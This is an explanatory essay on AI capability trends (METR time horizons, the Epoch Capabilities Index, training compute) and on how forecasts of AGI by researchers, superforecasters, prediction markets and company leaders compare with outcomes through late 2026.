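Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index covers more kinds of task than METR's horizon, but its points have no everyday meaning, unlike the hours of human work in which METR's horizon is measured.

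Epoch puts the recent pace of its index at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. The index and the horizon therefore show roughly the same pace, but they are not independent, because the rule is based on models scored on both.

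Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, has grown quickly for longer. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and in 2024 Epoch AI estimated that it was growing four- to fivefold a year for leading models. Unlike the other two trends, which track what models can do, this one tracks what developers put into them.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count compute trends among the inputs that carry a genuine predictive signal. They also warn that nobody has independently validated the influential forecasting models that use them. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their RAND report, which people then checked and revised.)

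### How the trend has held up since 2025

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. On the long-run trend of one doubling every 207 days, the best models should have reached about five hours by February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, but a forecast based on that trend would have been too cautious, whereas Simon's was too optimistic.

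AI may now be speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports their finding that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

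Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

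If OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is comparable with Epoch's 14, its speed-up is much smaller than Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff also estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the index rose only about twice as fast. Either they overestimated the benefit or most of it did not turn into better models.

### From twelve hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as the target for their extrapolation because they reasoned that new employees typically start to become useful after about a month. Reaching that target from a 12-hour horizon takes log₂(167 ÷ 12) = 3.8 doublings.

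METR first put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about one hour. From there, the same target takes about 7.3 doublings. The table counts from February 2026:

| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months (January 2027) | 21 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 29 months (July 2028) |
| 207 days | 26 months (April 2028) | 50 months (April 2030) |

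The dates also depend on the starting model. Naam's version of METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, only weeks after Opus 4.6. Starting from Mythos would require almost two fewer doublings in the last column. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a working year of 2,000 hours, but calls the resulting dates an extrapolation rather than a forecast.

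### From software to all cognitive work

If the trend continues and a model reaches a horizon of 167 hours in May 2027, it would complete about half of a set of software tasks that each take a skilled person a month. A forecaster who calls this AGI must also assume that any system able to do this can do nearly all other cognitive work at a human level.

Kwa and colleagues say in a footnote that they forecast a one-month horizon on software tasks, not "1-month AGI", the researcher Richard Ngo's term for a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for the task. Readers of METR's chart are often less careful. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

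The premise has some support. Kwa and colleagues note that abilities in different areas of AI have tended to improve together. Programming is also an unusually useful skill for a machine, because a system that can write any program can automate parts of many other jobs, including AI research.

But METR's original tasks differ from most work in ways that favour machines. They have clear goals, they rarely involve other people, and a program can score the result. Automatic scoring matters because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check them. A model could therefore get much better at programming while improving slowly at negotiating or teaching. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure to a wider audience, cautioned that the models of the time could not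 reliably do even low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

METR has since tested the premise more directly, using longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some of their other abilities kept improving exponentially, so for now progress on checkable tasks is a poor guide to how well models do at tasks that require judgment.

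### Reliability and the limits of the scale

An employer would rarely be satisfied with work that fails half the time. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was more than ten times shorter.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests a simple model for estimating an agent's horizon at higher success rates. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would then have a horizon of just under four hours at 80% and about ten minutes at 99%. The measured gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons are larger than this model implies.

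In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. For 80% reliability, this supports the usual reply that requiring higher reliability only delays the date. The delay is between ten months and two years on the figures in the table above. But METR had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at 95% reliability or above, which a hospital or a bank would want.

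A second problem is that the extrapolation goes far beyond the range METR could measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, treated values above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks METR had in May 2026. A target of 167 hours is more than ten times that limit. If a model solves nearly every task in the set, its estimated horizon depends on a few of the longest ones, and one lucky success can change it a lot. The November update adds much longer tasks, but people have to estimate how long many of these would take, so the new values may be less precise.

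A third objection is that some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult 228 METR tasks were for 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth after GPT-4 was therefore less impressive than it looked. But difficulty rose fairly steadily above 30 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than four doublings past that point.

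Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such scales. He argues that no unit of AI capability always represents the same amount, the way a degree of temperature does. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. If he is right, exponential growth in the time horizon doesn't show that intelligence is growing exponentially. It can still be useful to know that a model now completes day-long tasks, as long as readers treat the number only as a measure of task length.

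### Benchmarks and real research work

Naam argues that data from inside AI companies, which can be used to check the benchmarks, contradict the trend. He calculates that AI achieves an 80% success rate on real research tasks only when they are no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from the capabilities index and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long.

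In September 2026 Naam found no acceleration in OpenAI's figures for the first half of the year. He concludes from newer figures, which OpenAI published in November, that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

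Both can be right. Suppose success rates follow a curve like METR's, with the two groups of tasks placed at their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. OpenAI's percentages then imply roughly these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changes. By October, success depended less on a task's length than it had in March. This is consistent with agents getting better at long tasks but still failing many short ones for other reasons, such as vague instructions or missing context. The 80% figures are very rough because they lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

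Part of the gap between benchmarks and real work may come from which people are timed to measure how long tasks take. When METR tried some of its own programming jobs as tests, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A task that takes an outsider 12 hours might therefore take an insider, such as an OpenAI researcher, between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

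This part of the gap would matter little to a forecast if it stayed constant. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 delays the date by about 20 months. But if the 80% horizon in real work keeps growing more slowly than on benchmarks, a fixed correction will not be enough.

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its own staff do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but the result shows that a model can lead an index and still fall short of what an ordinary job requires.

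### Whether the trend will continue

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the trend will stop short of AGI. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that a machine needs to learn how the physical world works and can't do so from text alone. The trend so far doesn't rule this out, because models could improve for years at programming and then level off at something else. His view would look weaker if the same models began to improve quickly at the judgment tasks in METR's update.

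Ord makes a less sweeping prediction, expecting "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work. One reason to expect this is that developers have recently gained a lot by shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, which they can do only once. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises total spending by only 9%. If it already uses half the budget, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

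Cost also limits the growth of computing power. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold each year, it would be 1,024 times as large after five years. Chips are getting cheaper much more slowly than that, so companies would have to keep increasing their spending by large multiples.

Kwa and colleagues expected that slower growth in compute would slow the growth of the time horizon and that automating AI research would speed it up. Nobody knows which effect will be larger. If the horizon doubled only once a year after February 2026, it would reach one month in late 2029, less than two years later than if it kept doubling every 207 days. A slowdown would therefore have to be severe, or start soon, to delay this milestone by decades.

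### Earlier extrapolations of computing power

Critics can reply that forecasters relied on a measured trend long before METR. Hans Moravec, David Waltz and Ray Kurzweil all extrapolated the growth of computing power, which engineers could measure far more exactly than anyone can measure a time horizon.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion calculations a second by comparing the whole brain with the retina, whose workings engineers partly understood. He then projected the falling cost of computing forward and concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would match it in 2030. He assumed that machines with enough power would make human-level intelligence possible fairly soon. Waltz made a similar argument from hardware the same year.

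Moravec's hardware forecast was good, but human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that performed about 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $5 million. By 2017 a graphics card priced under $1,000 was as fast, 13 years earlier than he had forecast.

He had compared computers with a working adult brain and left out the computation needed for learning. The Virginia Tech machine would have needed more than 30,000 years to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for an advanced system in the House bill. Researchers also still had to find the methods that turn computing power into ability, a task Armstrong and Sotala would classify as insight rather than grind.

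Kurzweil did more to defend the last step. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he estimated the brain's power at 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure, and expected brain scans to show programmers how to use the hardware. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Language models have already passed some versions of the test before that date, so his forecast looks much better than Simon's. But those models learned from text rather than by copying the brain. The thousandfold difference between his estimate and Moravec's also shows that the hardware trend alone was a poor guide to the date.

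### What measuring performance changes

Moravec had to guess how much ability a given amount of computing power would produce, whereas METR observes which tasks each model can complete, however much compute it uses. A forecaster using METR's results still has to assume that the trend will continue and that the tasks represent the rest of cognitive work.

An accurate forecast of performance on one task can still leave much uncertainty about when general intelligence will arrive. In 1990 Kurzweil used the steady rise in chess programs' ratings to predict that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. Deep Blue did so in 1997, but the trend in ratings did not provide a date for general intelligence.

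METR's tasks are much more varied than chess, and the models that do them also write, translate and answer questions about medicine. The leap from month-long software projects to AGI is therefore smaller than the leap from chess. Forecasters can also test the assumption while the trend continues, by comparing METR's horizon with success in OpenAI's research, Epoch's office work or tasks that need judgment, whereas Moravec had to wait for the hardware before he could learn that intelligence would not follow. So far these comparisons support forecasts of rapid progress in software more strongly than forecasts of AGI by the same dates.

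## What forecasters say now, and how forecasts since 2016 have turned out

As of December 2026, the latest published forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to 2098. The forecasters disagree about the evidence, but they also answered different questions, and some answered almost two years apart.

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people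 with outstanding records at predicting world events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts.

Some smaller groups expect AGI much sooner. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", moved its dates forward in November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) examines the prediction of "AGI 2027" that the investor Nathan Benaich made in his annual State of AI Report. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collects statements company leaders made in early 2025.

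| Forecasters | Date asked | Target | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| The same survey | October 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Full automation of labor | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI that most panelists recognise, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
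| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | A system at least equal to a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | In three to five years |
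| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Nathan Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, not defined | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Summer 2026 | AGI | 2029 to 2031 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Around January 2025 | AGI | Before January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | Models better than people "at almost everything" | 2027 or early 2028 |

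The AI Futures date is for a superhuman AI researcher, which is a narrower system than AGI. A company has such a system when it would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and his colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that a system able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which puts the median answer at three to five years. But 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough soon.

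### How much of the difference is wording

In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for full automation of labor was 69 years later than the median forecast for HLMI. HLMI requires that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor requires the same for every occupation. But occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

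Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as ability. The question was only about what machines could do, but respondents may have read it as including deployment. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of an abstract ability when they read "every task" and of specific workers, such as nurses, plumbers and priests, when they read "every occupation".

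The gap has shrunk with each survey, from about 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but 56 years is still far more than the difference between most optimists' and sceptics' forecasts. Someone could cite the 2024 survey's date of 2042 to show that researchers expect human-level AI within working lifetimes, or its date of 2098 to show that they don't.

The 2024 survey contains a similar contradiction about mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. That is 12 years after the median date for machines that do every task better than people, even though those tasks include proving theorems.

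Even with one definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50%, and others for the chance that it will exist in a given number of years. Someone who answers the first question with 2045 should, to be consistent, give a 50% chance when asked about 2045. But people asked about fixed years tend to give answers that imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

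To combine the answers, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's probabilities, averages the curves and reports the year when the average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the group's "median" is 2047, although two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by then. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the surveys in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* because choices like this one affect the result.

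### Who answers the surveys

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists earlier surveys with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

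The 2023 survey reported in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a response rate of 15%. A commenter on the paper objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. If those researchers also think human-level AI is far away, the published median is too early.

Another omission probably makes the survey's median too late. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey think they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies and universities, in which the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

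Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date because the questions have stayed nearly the same. The median forecast for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT appeared in that interval, but AI Impacts also increased the number of venues from two to six, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of the change.

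### The condition behind the panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. Because it must be commercially available, a company could have such a system for its own use years before the definition was met.

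Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median was 80%. They then gave a date on the assumption that this happens. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get the overall chance, one multiplies by 80%:

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
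| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 rather than 2050. This estimate is approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians and may come from different people. Even so, a newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate their confidence.

The panelists also predicted what other panelists would agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting AGI. A panelist who expects 30% of her colleagues to call progress "rapid" in 2030 may be certain that progress will be moderate and that 30% of them will misjudge it, so her answer doesn't mean she sees a 30% chance of rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has already had to correct its account of an earlier question of this kind.

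### Forecasts of test scores and milestones

The 2016 survey asked about specific milestones as well as HLMI, and some of its respondents' forecasts were too late and others too early. They thought AI would write high-school essays by about 2026, but chatbots were already competent at short essays in 2023. They also thought a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, which did not happen. Their date for AI driving a truck, 2027, has not yet passed.

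A clearer result comes from a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and debating the risks of AI and other threats (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Their squared-error scores are about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

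The tournament also covered three other AI tests, on mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had assigned probabilities of between 7% and 20% to the results that models achieved by mid-2025, and the experts between 21% and 44%. These four surprises are not independent, because the same advances in language models caused all of them.

More recent forecasts by the institute's panel and its members have also been too low. Todd, a writer on AI careers who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of them with the results:

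| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
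| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most panelists', so most of them missed by more than he did. His forecast for time horizons, six hours by the end of the year, was more accurate. He and most others also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Todd blames part of his error on thinking in percentage points. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems in a test, and its odds of solving a problem double every four months. After four months it solves about 4%. A forecaster who sees that two-point gain might add two more points every four months and predict 14% after two years. If the odds keep doubling, the score will be about 57%. Todd also doubted in early 2025 that the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend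 and the new one.

Researchers' forecasts for AI in mathematics may have been decades too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd, who had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, warns that validating it could take several years. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. If either proof stands, the AI Impacts survey's date of 2054 was 28 years too late.

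### Dated claims about arrival and impact

Well-known individuals have more often erred in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, had settled five of the 11 public predictions on its list by September. It counted one hit, the Olympiad gold medal, and four misses. Three of the misses were claims about 2025. The table adds two claims about 2026:

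| Person and date | Claim | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "We may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025 and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Graded as missed, but vague |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed for the industry |
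| Eric Schmidt, April 2025 | AI will replace the vast majority of programmers within a year | April 2026 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI will do most software engineering from start to finish in 6 to 12 months | January 2027 | Open for a few more weeks |

Musk said "probably". If that means a 60% chance, a forecaster should miss 40% of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence against them. Four misses in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is only about 2.6% if the events are independent. Altman said "may", which rules out almost nothing, so it is doubtful whether his claim should be scored.

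Whether Amodei's claim about code came true also depends on whose code he meant. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) cites later estimates that AI was writing 25% to 30% of the code at major companies. The share was much higher at Anthropic, where the head of its programming tool said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). But Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* put the share of merged code at over 80% in May. If that is right, AI had not clearly reached 90% even at Anthropic eight months after Amodei's deadline.

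Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. If the rule held for AGI, Altman's four years would become four to 12, and AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2037. However, Todd derived the rule from short-range claims, and it may not apply to a forecast of several years.

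Many of the leaders' claims about AGI itself can't be judged yet. In January 2025 Amodei was "relatively confident" that models would become better than people at almost everything over the next two or three years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2027. Altman gave Donald Trump a forecast that runs until the end of Trump's term, according to a New York Times report cited by Axios. Axios complains that a date a few years ahead is convenient because most people will have forgotten the promise by then.

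### The grading of "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project published "AI 2027" in April 2025. The scenario gives dated steps toward superintelligence at the end of 2027, which makes it easier to grade than a single date for AGI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028 when it was published. Another team member wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team's other medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested reading the scenario as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

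The team has since moved its dates both later and earlier. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. Its representative dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Japanese trade article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026).

In February 2026 the team graded its scenario and found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. At that pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 48, putting the scenario's last steps in about April 2029. Todd reports that by August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. That would put the last steps between spring 2028 and early 2029. The team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

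The forecasts changed much more in November, after METR's researchers reported from inside Anthropic. Lifland and his colleagues infer from that report that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it was historically, which they say puts the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't contradict the lower grades, because AI can be behind the scenario's schedule while progressing faster than the scenario predicted for this point. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

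Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. To make a new forecast, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Their median was February 2027. This method is reasonable if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but such an unlikely result is also evidence that the model is wrong. Lifland and his colleagues could not establish why it had failed.

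They also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These results agree fairly well, but most depend on data from a single company, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam thinks AI Futures greatly overestimates how long a task AI can do in real research.

Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved later over a similar period. Sarma and colleagues say the forecasts had shortened from 50 years to five as of 2025, or about 2030, even for the question that includes a robotics test. In July 2026, the median for that question was October 2032. The five-year figure is rounded, but the expected date seems to have moved about two years later while models were beating forecasts on written tests.

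### Whether panels are too cautious and executives too bold

These cases suggest that panels often underestimate test scores while prominent individuals name arrival dates that are too early, but there are exceptions. The 2016 panel was too optimistic about laundry, and the superforecasters underestimated revenue, which isn't a test score. Rodney Brooks, one of the individuals, expected the press to report by 2020 that the deep-learning era was over, but GPT-3 appeared that year.

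Schmidt made both kinds of forecast in 2025. He was wrong about programmers' jobs, expecting change too early. But Todd credits him as one of the few people who predicted this year's progress in mathematics, where answers can be checked. Schmidt made that prediction in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One man's record can't establish a rule, but it suggests that a forecast's accuracy depends on what is being predicted as well as on who makes it.

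The way people collect predictions could produce much of the pattern of over-optimism. Keenable lists 29 missed predictions, 12 of them from the past decade, and includes a prediction only if its deadline passed unmet. A prediction that something will happen by 2025 can miss that deadline only by being too optimistic. If the event happens in 2023, the prediction comes true and is left off the list. Eleven of the 12 recent entries were too optimistic, but a list of missed deadlines would look like that even if most forecasters were too cautious.

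Forecasts of test scores can have the opposite problem. Suppose a panel predicts that AI will pass nine tests in 2030, and AI actually passes one a year from 2026 to 2034. The panel is right on average. But at the end of 2027, AI has passed two tests early, and nobody can yet see that it will pass four others late. Todd's comparison has this weakness, since in 2026 he could already count a forecast for 2030 as too low. The tournament's results do not, because they all concern scores by a fixed date that has passed.

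As with the older predictions, people who volunteer a date for AGI tend to expect it sooner than people who are asked for one, since panelists have to answer even if they have nothing striking to say.

Forecasters who publish a whole list and grade all of it avoid some of this selection. Of the ten predictions in last year's State of AI Report, Benaich counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, according to Lee. When a prediction has several conditions, Benaich grades it on all of them. But his "AGI 2027" prediction has no conditions, so Lee doubts that anyone will be able to grade it.

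### Why nobody's forecast of AGI has a score yet

Neither record includes a resolved forecast of AGI under a stated definition. Sarma and colleagues count this lack among the field's main weaknesses. The main survey medians lie between 2042 and 2116, so the results to date would look much the same whether researchers were well calibrated or badly wrong. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so if it doesn't arrive by then, that will be the outcome they thought most likely.

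We might still learn from the surprises on tests whether forecasts of AGI are too late, but only if test scores are a good guide to AGI. A forecaster who sees AI reach a mathematics benchmark three years earlier than she expected can conclude that AGI is closer, or that the benchmark was easier than she thought. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists seem to have reacted cautiously. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their rating of the impact they expect AI to have by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The ratings are on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9.

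The November forecasts from AI Futures will be much more informative than the surveys because they give high probabilities to near-term events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that a system able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and another gives 5%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 50 to 5, or ten to one, but if it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 95 to 50, or about two to one. The result will be hard to score if the companies agree to slow down in 2027, because Lifland and his colleagues made their main forecast on the assumption that nobody would deliberately slow down.

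## Whether AGI is a useful thing to plan around

Planning around AGI's arrival means relying on forecast dates whose accuracy nobody has been able to check, for an event that people define differently. Some critics would drop AGI as a goal even if the dates were reliable, though they disagree about what should replace it.

### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) address AI researchers rather than governments. They describe six "traps", problems in choosing goals that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

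- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and wrongly assume they want the same thing.
- **Supercharging bad science:** a vague goal leads to vague experiments, whose results nobody can refute.
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers treat a definition of intelligence as purely technical, although it depends on which abilities they think matter.
- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck decides which goals people pursue.
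- **Generality debt:** developers count on a system being "general" and put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized exclusion:** experts in other fields, and the people whom AI will affect, have little say in the goals.

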